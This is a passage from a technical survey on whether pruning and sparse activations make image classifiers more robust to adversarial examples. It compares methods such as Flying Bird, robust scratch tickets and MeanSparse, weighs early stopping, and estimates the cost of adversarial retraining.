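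Other evidence that pruning improves robustness is thin. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a review, cites work that proved a link between sparse weights and robustness and found that sparsity helped under adversarial training. It also cites several groups who found that pruning without regard to robustness can reduce it. Piras and colleagues describe a study in which pruning helped networks without adversarial training, but the study tested only the FGSM attack.

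Grouped-kernel pruning (SR-GKP), a 2023 method, starts from the opposite observation, that ordinary pruned networks are fragile under attack. A kernel is the block of weights that connects one filter to one input channel, such as the nine weights in the small layer from the first section. The method deletes kernels in groups, which is finer than removing whole filters but still leaves a regular structure that ordinary hardware can exploit. In the survey by Piras and colleagues, it is the only method that uses ordinary training both before and after pruning, so any robustness it gains must come from the choice of kernels. The original tests used FGSM and PGD attacks with fewer than ten steps. Piras and colleagues could not get the code to work on their networks, so no AutoAttack result supports the claim of robustness.

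The newest evidence comes from domain generalisation, which trains a network on several kinds of image, such as photographs and cartoons, and tests it on a kind it has never seen, such as sketches. Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026), in *Domain-Aware Pruning*, suspected that some weights encode quirks of one kind of image and that deleting them would help. For each weight, they compare the signs of the gradients from every pair of training domains:

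a = sign(gₘ) · sign(gₙ)

The result is 1 if domains m and n would both raise the weight or both lower it, and −1 if they disagree. If photographs and paintings would raise a weight but cartoons would lower it, one pair agrees and two disagree. The method learns a probability of keeping each weight, protects weights on which the domains agree, and then deletes every weight whose probability is below one half.

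Networks with 80% of their weights removed kept over 98% of the dense networks' accuracy on unseen domains and were more accurate than them under FGSM and PGD attacks. This agrees with what Guo and colleagues found in 2018 on an easier kind of task. It also has the same weakness. The dense networks had been trained to handle new kinds of image, not attacks, so they were easy to outperform under attack.

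Robustness measured with FGSM and PGD could also have a simpler explanation. Deleting weights can change the scale of a network's output scores, which is enough to mask the gradient that both attacks use. Testing with AutoAttack would help rule this out. It would be more useful to prune an adversarially trained network in the same way and compare it with a dense one trained for just as long.

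## Finding sparse networks before or during adversarial training

Methods that choose the sparse network before or during adversarial training allow a fairer comparison with a dense one, because both networks can train for the same number of epochs. In the most detailed study of this kind, sparse networks were clearly more robust than the dense one at the end of training. But the dense network had been about as robust at its best epoch, so most of the advantage disappears if its training stops there.

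### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that during adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaks and then falls while the loss on training images continues to decrease. In ordinary training, test accuracy usually improves or levels off. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and ended at 48.6%. On ImageNet at 4/255, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

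The simplest remedy is early stopping. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training, and kept the network from the epoch that scored highest. A ResNet-18 chosen this way had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test images, almost the same as the 53.3% from the epoch that did best on the test images. With early stopping, standard adversarial training also matched TRADES, whose published result had come from an early epoch.

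Other remedies, used alone, did worse than early stopping. An ℓ1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights and so pushes many of them towards zero, left robust accuracy at 47.0% at the end of training. Cutout, which blanks out part of each training image, left it at 51.2%. Only extra unlabelled images improved much on early stopping, raising robust accuracy to 59.8%, but only when combined with early stopping.

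Fewer free weights might reduce robust overfitting because they leave the network less capacity to memorise the training images. A dense ResNet-18 can end adversarial training with about 82% robust accuracy on its training images but only 44% on test images.

But size can't be the whole explanation. Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting in networks of every width they trained, though the wider ones were generally more robust. In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) proved that very large networks can fit their adversarial training examples almost perfectly and still do well on new ones, under certain conditions on the data and the perturbation budget. They constructed such networks but didn't show that training would find them.

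### Choosing the mask early

The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a dense, randomly initialised network contains a small subnetwork, called a winning ticket, that can match the full network when trained alone from the same initial weights. The usual way to find one is to train the dense network, delete the smallest weights, reset the rest to their initial values, and repeat.

Ye and colleagues mostly failed to find winning tickets under adversarial training on MNIST, but Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, found them on CIFAR-10. They attributed the earlier failure to pruning each layer separately, which can leave small layers with too few weights. When they ranked the weights across all layers and removed 80% of them from a ResNet-18, its robust accuracy under 100-step PGD was 48.2%, compared with 49.4% for the dense network.

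Repeated training makes the search computationally intensive. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Sparsity Winning Twice*, proposed a method called Robust Bird that needs less computation. It starts with ordinary training, which is much faster than adversarial training, and after each epoch computes a mask of the weights that would remain if the smallest were pruned. The search stops once the mask has barely changed for several epochs. The remaining weights are then reset to their initial values, and adversarial training begins with the mask fixed.

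A mask from adversarial training worked no better than one from ordinary training. On CIFAR-100 with 95% of the weights removed, the mask from ordinary training led to 24.8% robust accuracy, compared with 24.4% for one found using PGD.

### Letting the mask change

Flying Bird, the second method in *Sparsity Winning Twice*, starts from a random mask and revises it during adversarial training, so it can restore connections that turn out to be useful, which a fixed mask can't do. Every 2,000 training steps, it removes the active weights with the smallest magnitudes and activates the same number of inactive connections, choosing those with the largest gradients. For example, if a layer's active weights are 0.9, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.05 and the method replaces one of them, it drops 0.05 and adds the inactive connection whose weight would reduce the loss fastest, starting it at zero. The method replaces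 fewer connections as training goes on.

Flying Bird+ also adjusts the pruning rate. If the gap between robust accuracy on training and validation images has grown in most of the recent epochs, it deletes more weights. If the validation loss has stopped improving, it adds more back.

These results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues trained each network for 200 epochs against ten-step PGD and tested it with 20-step PGD at 8/255. The robust generalisation gap is the difference between robust accuracy on training and test images. Each small dense network has as many weights as the sparse networks it is grouped with.

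| Network | Best epoch | Last epoch | Robust generalisation gap | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 51.10% | 43.61% | 38.82 points | 100% |
| **80% pruned** | | | | |
| Small dense | 49.04% | 44.18% | 21.68 | 9% |
| Random mask with calculated layer rates | 51.12% | 46.74% | 25.41 | 31% |
| Robust Bird | 50.18% | 46.10% | 23.37 | 27% |
| Flying Bird | 51.62% | 46.37% | 28.90 | 31% |
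| Flying Bird+ | 51.70% | 47.51% | 23.89 | 16% |
| **90% pruned** | | | | |
| Small dense | 46.81% | 45.48% | 13.86 | 3% |
| Random mask with calculated layer rates | 49.74% | 48.05% | 15.95 | 18% |
| Robust Bird | 49.09% | 46.56% | 16.62 | 17% |
| Flying Bird | 50.97% | 48.10% | 20.07 | 18% |
| Flying Bird+ | 50.88% | 49.27% | 15.16 | 9% |

At the last epoch, every sparse network in the table is more robust than the dense one, by up to 5.7 points. The smaller gap between training and test robust accuracy is weaker evidence of a benefit, because a gap can also shrink when a network does worse on its training images. If the gap refers to the last epoch, robust accuracy on training images was 82.4% for the dense network and 64.4% for Flying Bird+ at 90% sparsity. That difference accounts for 18 points of the 23.7-point reduction in the gap. The small dense network has the smallest gap in the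 table and is also the least robust at its best epoch.

The random masks, which use a formula to set how many weights each layer keeps but pick those weights at random, did better than Robust Bird at both pruning rates. The choice of individual weights therefore seems to matter less than how many each layer keeps, as the results with LAMP's rates also suggested for pruning after training. Flying Bird starts from a random mask of this kind and lets it change during training, which added 0.5 points at 80% pruning and 1.2 points at 90% at the best epoch, but nothing by the last epoch.

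The computation figures assume hardware that skips every multiplication by zero. Standard chips rarely do this when the zeros are scattered, so the real savings would be smaller. The pruning rates given for Flying Bird+ are only starting rates. With a starting rate of 80%, the finished network needed less computation than Flying Bird at 90%, so it had probably lost far more than 80% of its weights.

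### Sparsity or early stopping?

If sparsity itself made networks more robust, sparse networks should also beat a dense network that stops training at its best epoch. Under AutoAttack, at a pruning rate of 80%, they did not:

| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, best epoch | CIFAR-10, last epoch | CIFAR-100, best epoch | CIFAR-100, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 47.41% | 41.59% | 23.16% | 17.68% |
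| Robust Bird | 45.90% | 42.45% | 21.29% | 18.00% |
| Flying Bird | 47.55% | 43.57% | 22.74% | 19.44% |
| Flying Bird+ | 47.06% | 44.09% | 22.90% | 20.31% |

The early-stopped dense network is within 0.2 points of the best sparse one on CIFAR-10 and ahead of all three sparse networks on CIFAR-100. It is also ahead of every sparse network at its last epoch. Sparsity therefore mostly acts as a regulariser here, limiting how closely the network fits its training images, but it is weaker than early stopping. CIFS, the channel-suppression method, showed a similar pattern.

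Sparsity doesn't reliably reduce robust overfitting. When Flying Bird removed 60% of a ResNet-18's weights, robust accuracy fell by 7.6 points between the best epoch and the last, compared with 7.5 for the dense network. In a WideResNet-34-10, the fall was 7.9 points for the dense network, 8.6 with 80% of the weights removed and 8.1 with 90% removed. This network has roughly four times as many weights as a ResNet-18, so removing 90% of them leaves about as many as removing 60% from the smaller network. Overfitting seems to ease only when the total number of remaining weights is small.

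Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Binary Models by Pruning Randomly-initialized Networks*, provide an outside check. They retrained Flying Bird at a pruning rate of 99% and compared it with dense networks that used early stopping. These are the AutoAttack results:

| Dataset and network | Budget | Dense, early-stopped | Small dense | Flying Bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 41.50% | 28.13% | 42.15% |
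| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 8/255 | 43.26% | 38.81% | 45.86% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 8/255 | 43.24% | 26.03% | 35.91% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 4/255 | 36.63% | 27.68% | 35.91% |
| ImageNet100, ResNet-34 | 2/255 | 53.92% | 25.40% | 37.70% |

Flying Bird beat the dense network in two comparisons and lost in three, badly on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Even the two wins are doubtful, because the dense networks were weak. The dense ResNet-18 scored 41.50%, about six points less than the one in *Sparsity Winning Twice* at its best epoch. The learning-rate schedule may be partly responsible, since Rice and colleagues found that lowering the rate gradually gave a lower peak than cutting it suddenly.

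Sparsity does much better in the comparison with small dense networks, where Flying Bird was more robust in all five rows, by 7 to 14 points. For a fixed number of weights, a large sparse network is therefore better than a small dense one. This is a good reason to use sparse training when memory is limited, but not when robustness is the only aim.

Weight averaging also limits robust overfitting, by replacing the final weights with their average over many training steps to smooth out late fluctuations. Distillation, another smoothing method, trains the network on another network's predictions as well as the labels. Several of the same researchers had already studied smoothing in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). When they added Flying Bird+ to these methods on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose further. This is the best evidence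 that sparsity improves robustness in a way the other regularisers don't, but it comes from a single architecture and dataset.

Later work on training with changing masks has also tested networks on accidental image corruption, such as noise and blur, without an attacker. In *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-34 with half its weights removed and found it more accurate than a dense one under 18 of 19 kinds of corruption. They also attributed the benefit to regularisation, which they think makes the network rely less on fine detail.

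In 2026, Sazdar and colleagues suggested that their pruned networks did better than dense ones under attack because deleting weights smoothed the loss. They acknowledged that a weight that gets conflicting signals from different kinds of image isn't necessarily one an attacker can exploit. They didn't train their networks adversarially, so their results can't show whether sparsity reduces robust overfitting.

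### Returning the weights to a dense network

Wang and colleagues tried to combine the supposed benefits of sparsity with the capacity of a large network. Their method, Inverse Weights Inheritance, has four steps:

1. Find a winning ticket in a dense network.
2. Give the ticket 120 epochs of adversarial training.
3. Put its weights back in their places in the dense network, and reset all the other weights to their initial random values.
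4. Train the whole network for another 45 epochs, or until it converges.

Wang and colleagues call the finished network sparse, although it is dense, because more of its weights are close to zero than after normal adversarial training. They justify the term with a theorem that gives a bound on the Lipschitz constant, and this bound falls as the norms of the weight matrices shrink. They also apply the bound to the number of nonzero weights by setting the norm's exponent p to 0, but the theorem's conditions allow only p = 2 and p = ∞. The theorem therefore covers the size of the weights but not how many are zero.

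The VGG-16 gained more than the ResNet-18. Under 100-step PGD on CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18's accuracy went from 49.4% to between 48.9% and 50.3%, depending on the ticket's pruning rate and when training stopped. The VGG-16's accuracy rose from 44.7% to between 47.0% and 47.6%. However, the plain VGG-16 in *Sparsity Winning Twice* reached 48.3% at its best epoch under 20-step PGD, so the method may only have made up for a weak baseline. There were no AutoAttack results.

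Wang and colleagues also tried a penalty that directly encourages sparsity, and it failed. If sparse weights caused the improvement, the penalty should have helped. The short final stage could plausibly explain the improvement instead, because 45 epochs give the dense network less time to overfit.

### Robust subnetworks with random weights

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, asked whether adversarial training needs to change the weights. They kept a network's random initial weights fixed and searched only for a mask. The search learns a score for each weight, using adversarial examples from seven-step PGD. HYDRA also learns a score for each weight, with the same objective, but it starts from an adversarially trained network and fine-tunes it afterwards.

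A small change in a score usually leaves the mask unchanged, so the true gradient is zero. The method therefore computes gradients as if the mask were equal to the scores. Suppose four weights have scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, and the network keeps the two with the highest scores. If an update lowers the second score to 0.5 and raises the third to 0.6, the third weight replaces the second.

In the version that worked best, all the weights in a layer have the same size and differ only in sign, so the search decides which positive and negative connections to use. With 20% of the weights kept, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was only 2.1 points less accurate under 20-step PGD than an adversarially trained dense network. Deleting whole channels didn't work, probably because a random channel is unlikely to be useful without training.

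The search for these subnetworks ran for 160 epochs on adversarial examples, so, like HYDRA's search, it is a form of adversarial training. It is therefore misleading for Fu and colleagues to describe the subnetworks as having "inborn robustness" without any training. Their results do show that choosing connections can largely replace adjusting weights.

AutoAttack confirmed that many of the subnetworks were robust, but none did better than the dense network they came from:

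| Share of weights kept | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-32 |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, with adversarial training | 46.39% | 49.66% |
| 5% | 45.75% | 48.90% |
| 10% | 45.30% | 43.91% |
| 20% | 42.55% | 46.80% |
| 30% | 45.14% | 48.91% |
| 50% | 42.19% | 48.28% |

The irregular results make it hard to identify a best level of sparsity. At least one figure also looks wrong. For the WideResNet with 10% of its weights, letting the attacker change each pixel by up to 12/255 instead of 8/255 lowered accuracy by only 0.24 points.

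Fu and colleagues ran the same search inside dense networks that had already undergone adversarial training, and the resulting subnetworks were consistently more robust than those found among random weights. They concluded that having many weights during adversarial training still matters, even if most are deleted later.

They also proposed a defence that switches at random between six subnetworks of the same network. It raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD from 50.2% to 63.9%, mainly because adversarial examples for one subnetwork often fail on another. Two adaptive attacks that used information from all six lowered this to 57.6% and 59.1%. AutoAttack, which wasn't designed for this defence, lowered it to 51.9%, so the adaptive attacks were too weak to measure the defence's robustness.

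### Binary weights

Liu and colleagues took the idea further by setting every weight to +1 or −1 and deleting 99% of them. The resulting network needs very little memory because it stores only the position and sign of each remaining weight.

Two changes made this possible. The first was to prune large layers more heavily than small ones. A layer with n weights keeps a number proportional to nᵖ, so every layer keeps the same share of its weights when p = 1 and the same number when p = 0. Liu and colleagues found that p = 0.1 worked best at 99% pruning. With that setting, a layer with a thousand times as many weights as another keeps only about twice as many. Robust accuracy was 44.9% with p = 0.1, compared with 34.6% for equal shares.

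The other change was to normalise the output scores. Weights of ±1 make these scores very large, which leaves almost no gradient for images the network already classifies correctly and makes training unstable. Normalising them raised the best robust accuracy from 41.0% to 45.1%.

These are results under AutoAttack for a ResNet-34, with the same budgets as in the retest of Flying Bird:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet100 |
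|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, ordinary weights | 43.26% | 36.63% | 53.92% |
| Dense, binary weights | 40.34% | 26.49% | 34.20% |
| Robust scratch ticket, 99% pruned | 34.95% | 21.96% | 17.54% |
| Binary subnetwork, 99% pruned | 45.06% | 34.83% | 33.04% |

The binary subnetwork beat the dense binary network on both CIFAR datasets, even though its weights never changed. Its lead over the ordinary dense network on CIFAR-10 is less convincing because that baseline was weak. On ImageNet100, it was almost 21 points less robust than the ordinary dense network. The dense binary network did almost as badly there, so restricting the weights to two values probably caused much of the gap.

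## Why most methods need new training, and how much

Most of the methods discussed so far involve retraining a network, but not always from scratch. Many pruning methods start from a trained network, and stochastic activation pruning needs no retraining. Pruning methods still often take a lot of computation, because long adversarial training usually follows the pruning.

### What a sparse operation does to a finished network

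Training fits each layer to the outputs of the layer before it. Suppose a unit adds up 100 activations. For a typical image, ten of them are 1.0 and ninety are 0.1, so the sum is 19. Many convolutional networks then apply batch normalisation, which computes

z = g · (x − μ)/σ + b

Here x is the sum, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation recorded during training, and g and b are learned numbers. If μ = 19, σ = 2, g = 1 and b = 0, an image with a sum of 19 gives z = 0. The ReLU that follows passes on z for images with larger sums and outputs zero for the rest.

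Adding a top-k operation that keeps only the ten largest activations reduces the sum to 10 and z to −4.5, so the unit outputs zero for practically every image. Changing μ to 10 fixes this but doesn't restore the ninety small activations, which supplied almost half of the original sum. If only those small activations differed between cats and dogs, the unit can no longer tell the two apart, and the network needs new training to distinguish them in some other way.

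Most transformers normalise each input with its own statistics, so they have no recorded averages to go out of date, but they still lose the small activations.

Deleting weights causes similar damage. *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning* (Saikumar and Varghese, 2025) traces it through the layers. With fewer terms in each sum, the sums vary less from image to image. Batch normalisation still divides by the standard deviation measured before pruning, which is now too large, so the next layer receives a weaker signal and weakens it further. If each of 25 layers preserves 90% of the variance, only 0.9²⁵, or about 7%, remains. A ResNet-20 with 90% of its weights removed put more than 99.4% of CIFAR-10 images in the same class.

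Their remedy is to recompute μ and σ from 6,400 training images and leave every weight alone. These are clean accuracies:

| Network | Pruning rate | Before pruning | After pruning | After recomputing μ and σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 91.57% | 88.44% | 90.66% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 80% | 91.57% | 54.01% | 78.50% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 91.57% | 11.79% | 49.16% |
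| MobileNet, ImageNet | 50% | 71.96% | 62.61% | 70.48% |
| MobileNet, ImageNet | 80% | 71.96% | 0.11% | 43.37% |

Some larger networks recovered much better. With 80% of its weights removed, ResNeXt-101 went from below 4.1% accuracy on ImageNet to 78.9% after the repair. Saikumar and Varghese call the weakened signal the root cause of the damage, which fits the results at moderate pruning rates. But with 90% of its weights removed, the ResNet-20 was still 42 points below its original accuracy after the repair, so the deleted weights must have mattered too.

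*Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) found the same fault in networks that detect attacks on household devices. In most of the convolutional networks whose first layer had lost too many weights, one pass of unlabelled data recovered 83 to 92% of the lost performance. The repair recovered less where pruning had also destroyed information.

### How far a network can go without retraining

Moderate weight pruning often needs no retraining. *Fast On-the-fly Retraining-free Sparsification of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ashouri, Abdelrahman and Dos Remedios, 2018) set the smallest weights of five ImageNet networks to zero and could remove between 50% and 73% of the weights before top-5 accuracy fell by 5%. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses, so top-1 accuracy, the usual measure, would probably have fallen more.

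Activations are harder to make sparse than weights without losing accuracy. Kurtz, Kopinsky and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing and Exploiting Activation Sparsity for Fast Neural Network Inference*, raised the threshold of ReLU so that small positive values also became zero. Without retraining, they could add less than 3% to the average sparsity of a ResNet-18 with almost no loss of accuracy. Retraining allowed more, but each layer had a sharp limit beyond which even long retraining failed to restore accuracy, whereas accuracy falls gradually as weights are removed. They suspected that too little information was passing through the layer, forward or backward.

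This helps to explain why k-winners-take-all has to be part of training. ReLU set 53% of the activations in a standard ResNet-50 to zero, but a k-winners-take-all layer with γ = 0.1 sets 90% to zero. Xiao and colleagues approached that level gradually.

How well a language model tolerates sparsity without retraining depends on the model and on which units the method drops. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prox*, report that earlier training-free methods lose substantial quality at high sparsity, and they attribute this to poor selection of units. Their method selects units better and loses less quality. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* reports that, among larger models, instruction-tuned models tolerate more activation sparsity than those with pretraining alone.

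None of these experiments involved an attack. The clearest evidence on robust networks comes from Ye and colleagues, who removed filters from adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks and tested them without retraining. In almost every case, both clean and robust accuracy fell to 10%, the score for random guessing among ten classes. The test was severe, since even the mildest version removed half of the filters in each layer. The networks also used batch normalisation, and Ye and colleagues don't mention recomputing its statistics, so some of the lost accuracy may have been easy to recover.

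Adversarial retraining restored most of the accuracy the networks had lost. The next table gives their robust accuracy under PGD, alongside results from the more elaborate ADMM method. The full network's robust accuracy was 49.31%.

| Share of the filters kept | Pruned only | Pruned, then retrained | ADMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | about 10% | 46.4% | 48.00% |
| 1/4 | about 10% | 46.17% | 47.19% |
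| 1/8 | about 10% | 42.14% | 42.86% |
| 1/16 | about 10% | 36.18% | 37.99% |

ADMM's advantage is less than two points throughout, so retraining accounts for nearly all the recovery.

### Four levels of cost

The methods fall into four levels according to what has to change:

1. **Training from scratch:** all the weights start from random values, with the sparse operation or added module in place for most or all of the training.
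2. **Adversarial fine-tuning:** the weights start from a trained network and then train further on adversarial examples.
3. **Learning a mask or module:** the network's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only the mask or an added part.
4. **Collecting statistics:** the network processes some data once, and nothing is trained.

The table groups the main methods by level. It also includes two that fit none of the four levels, because one fine-tunes on unaltered images and the other needs no preparation.

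| Method | Needs adversarial examples? | Cost of running the finished network |
|---|---|---|
| **Training from scratch** | | |
| k-winners-take-all | Optional | About the same |
| Top-k Transformer | No | Lower if the hardware skips zeros |
| CAS, CIFS, FSR | Yes | Slightly higher |
| Robust Bird, Flying Bird, Twin-Rep | Yes | Lower if the hardware skips zeros |
| **Adversarial fine-tuning** | | |
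| ADMM, HYDRA, HARP | Yes | Lower if the hardware skips zeros |
| **Learning a mask or module** | | |
| Robust scratch tickets, binary subnetworks | Yes | Lower if the hardware skips zeros |
| Sparse autoencoder | No | Higher |
| **Collecting statistics** | | |
| MeanSparse | Only to choose its threshold | About the same |
| Recomputing μ and σ after pruning | No | Same as the pruned network |
| **Other** | | |
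| Filter or layer pruning with ordinary fine-tuning | No | Lower |
| Stochastic activation pruning | No | Several times higher |

HYDRA and HARP also learn a mask with the weights fixed, but they are in the fine-tuning group because their main results depend on later fine-tuning. MeanSparse adds little work, but it starts from an adversarially trained network.

More than half of the pruning methods that Piras and colleagues surveyed start from a trained network, so the claim that most methods need retraining from scratch is wrong for much of the pruning literature. In practice, the difference is smaller than this suggests, because HYDRA and HARP take 120 epochs in all, as many as CIFS needs for its entire training. Starting from a trained network avoids the original training only if the owner already has an adversarially trained one.

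Stochastic activation pruning is the clearest exception to the need for new training, because it scales up the surviving activations so that the next layer receives roughly the inputs it was trained on. Dhillon and colleagues found that it lowered the clean accuracy of an ordinary network by 6.5 points, but that of an adversarially trained one only from 75.0% to 74.1%. They averaged the predictions of several runs, so the method saves training but needs more computation for every image. It later failed as a defence, which shows that convenience is a poor basis for judging one.

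Fine-tuning on unaltered images also takes little compute. *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that pruning and a few epochs of such fine-tuning raised robustness by up to 4.29 points and gave results competitive with defences trained on adversarial images. That comparison is hard to believe unless the networks were tested against a strong attack, because networks without robust training rarely withstand one.

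*Supervised Robustness-preserving Data-free Neural Network Pruning* (2022) prunes networks without using data or retraining. It removes units gradually, guided by measures of robustness, because no later step can correct a mistake. It preserved robustness better than earlier data-free methods, but that doesn't show how it compares with adversarial fine-tuning.

### The price of adversarial training

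Each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass, the same as an ordinary weight update. Adversarial training with ten-step PGD therefore needs about 11 forward-backward passes per batch, compared with one in ordinary training.

The real ratio can be somewhat lower. The forward pass, the gradient for the activations and the gradient for the weights each take roughly the same amount of computation. An attack step needs only the first two, so ten attack steps and one weight update take 10 × 2 + 3 = 23 units, compared with 3 for an ordinary training step, a ratio of about 7.7.

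Yan and colleagues timed adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without CIFS:

| | Without CIFS | With CIFS |
|---|---|---|
| One epoch | 166 seconds | 172 seconds |
| 120 epochs | 5.5 hours | 5.7 hours |
| Testing with 20-step PGD | 53 seconds | 56 seconds |

The module adds 12 minutes to the training run. An ordinary epoch would take an estimated 15 to 22 seconds (166 seconds divided by 11 or by 7.7), so 120 of them would take 30 to 43 minutes. Adversarial training therefore accounts for about five of the 5.7 hours.

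Early stopping makes the extra training time for CIFS look larger. The plain network was most robust at around epoch 75, after about 3.5 hours, and the CIFS network at around epoch 90, after 4.3 hours, a difference of about 50 minutes.

The same arithmetic gives a rough price for other methods, in epochs of ordinary training on the same network. It counts each attack step as a full pass:

| Procedure | Epochs | Attack steps | Ordinary epochs |
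|---|---|---|---|
| CIFS, from scratch | 120 | 10 | 1,320 |
| HYDRA or HARP, starting from a robust network | 120 | 10 (assumed) | 1,320 |
| Robust scratch tickets, mask only | 160 | 7 | 1,280 |
| Standard CIFAR-10 training by Ye and colleagues | 300 | 10 | 3,300 |
| Recomputing μ and σ from 6,400 ImageNet images | 0.005, forwards only | 0 | less than 0.01 |

Keeping the weights fixed, as in the scratch-ticket method, saves almost no computation if the search for a mask uses adversarial examples. A 2022 method that Piras and colleagues cite prunes robust networks without adversarial examples, which would avoid the attack steps needed to generate them.

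Shorter fine-tuning might also help. Zimmer, Spiegel and Pokutta (2021), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Retraining*, showed that ordinary pruned networks recover quickly if the learning rate starts high enough and then falls steadily to zero. They removed 90% of a ResNet-50's weights and retrained it on ImageNet:

| Retraining | Small constant learning rate | Adjusted, falling learning rate |
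|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs | 56.75% | 69.56% |
| 5 epochs | 61.60% | 71.19% |
| 10 epochs | 64.61% | 71.99% |

Two epochs on the better schedule gave better results than ten on the other. For a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, about 100 epochs matched the results of a standard procedure that prunes and retrains in many rounds over 2,000 to 3,600 epochs.

Retraining all the weights may not even be necessary. *PERP* (2023) retrained only the biases and batch-normalisation parameters of a ResNet-50, about 0.21% of its parameters, and recovered much of the accuracy lost to pruning. Full retraining was still better at high pruning rates. Both studies measured clean accuracy, and robust accuracy may take longer to recover, but their results are a reason to test whether HYDRA and HARP need 100 epochs of fine-tuning.

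### Why this matters more for large pretrained models

Adversarially training a ResNet-18 takes an afternoon, so its owner can retrain it from scratch. Few people could retrain a large language model, and those who use one often don't have its training data either. Ashouri and colleagues described the same lack of training data among phone makers, whose software has to run networks that arrive inside other companies' apps.

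Even adding sparsity to a pretrained language model can take a lot of training. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) trained two such models, with 370 million and 2.7 billion weights, on another 4 billion tokens to make their activations sparser. The purpose was efficiency, so those tokens included no adversarial examples.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight and token. Training an ordinary model with 2.7 billion weights on 4 billion tokens therefore takes about 6.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 45 hours on a chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second. Ten attack steps per batch would raise this to between two and three weeks, and a model a hundred times larger would need four to six years of the same training on that chip. Attacks on text could take even longer, because they must search among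 separate words and often need far more than ten steps.

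## Adding sparsity to a model that is already trained

Two recent methods add sparsity to a trained model without changing its weights. MeanSparse, which Amini and colleagues proposed for image classifiers in 2024, removes small variations in each channel's activations. The other passes a language model's activations through a sparse autoencoder. Both appeared to make models harder to fool, but a later attack removed all of MeanSparse's advantage, and the attacks used to test the autoencoders were probably too weak.

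### How MeanSparse works

MeanSparse starts with one pass through the training images, which gives the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the activations in each channel. It then adds an operator at the network's activation functions that replaces any activation close to the mean with the mean itself:

output = μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and a otherwise

Here a is the activation that enters the operator, and α sets the width of the band around the mean. Suppose a channel has μ = 0.20 and σ = 0.40, and α is 0.25. The band then runs from 0.10 to 0.30, so 0.29 becomes 0.20 but 0.31 passes unchanged. An attack on this channel can have three different effects:

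| Activation before and after the attack | Output before and after | Change in activation | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22, 0.28 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.50, 0.52 | 0.50, 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.29, 0.31 | 0.20, 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

The operator erases changes inside the band and leaves changes outside it alone. At the edge of the band, the output jumps.

The outputs themselves are mostly not zero. What becomes sparse is the list of differences from the mean, a − μ. The operator is the exact solution of a small optimisation problem:

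minimise over z: ½(z − a)² + λ · (1 if z ≠ μ, 0 if z = μ), with λ = (ασ)²/2

The first term penalises changing the activation, and the second adds a fixed penalty, λ, for any output other than the mean. In the example, λ is 0.005. Moving 0.29 to the mean gives a penalty of ½ · 0.09² = 0.00405, which is less than λ, so 0.29 moves to the mean. Moving 0.31 would give 0.00605, which is more than λ, so 0.31 stays unchanged.

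The network needs no retraining mainly because the method replaces activations in the band with the mean instead of zero. Suppose a unit in the next layer adds up 100 independent, bell-curve-distributed activations from this channel. Their sum is 20 on average, and about 20 of them fall inside the band. Replacing those with the mean typically changes the sum by only about 0.26, because the errors are as often positive as negative. Setting them to zero would lower the sum by about 4. Top-k selection causes this larger kind of shift, which disrupts the layers that follow.

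The choice of α determines how much information the operator removes. This table assumes the same bell curve:

| α | Share of activations replaced | Share of the channel's variance removed | Size of the jump if σ = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 8% | 0.03% | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 0.4% | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 38% | 3.1% | 0.20 |
| 1.00 | 68% | 20% | 0.40 |

At α = 0.25, the operator replaces a fifth of the activations but removes less than half a percent of the variance, so clean accuracy should hardly change. A larger α erases larger disturbances, but it soon also removes useful differences between images. The best value depends on the network, and finding it is the only step that requires adversarial examples.

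Amini and colleagues timed the pass that collects the statistics at 102 seconds. One epoch of adversarial training with a ResNet-18 took Yan and colleagues 166 seconds, though on different hardware.

Amini and colleagues found that the method helps only when added to adversarial training. A likely reason is that an attack moves the activations of an ordinarily trained network much further, so most of the changes are too large for the band to absorb. A band wide enough to absorb them would also remove much of what the network uses to recognise the image.

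### The reported gains

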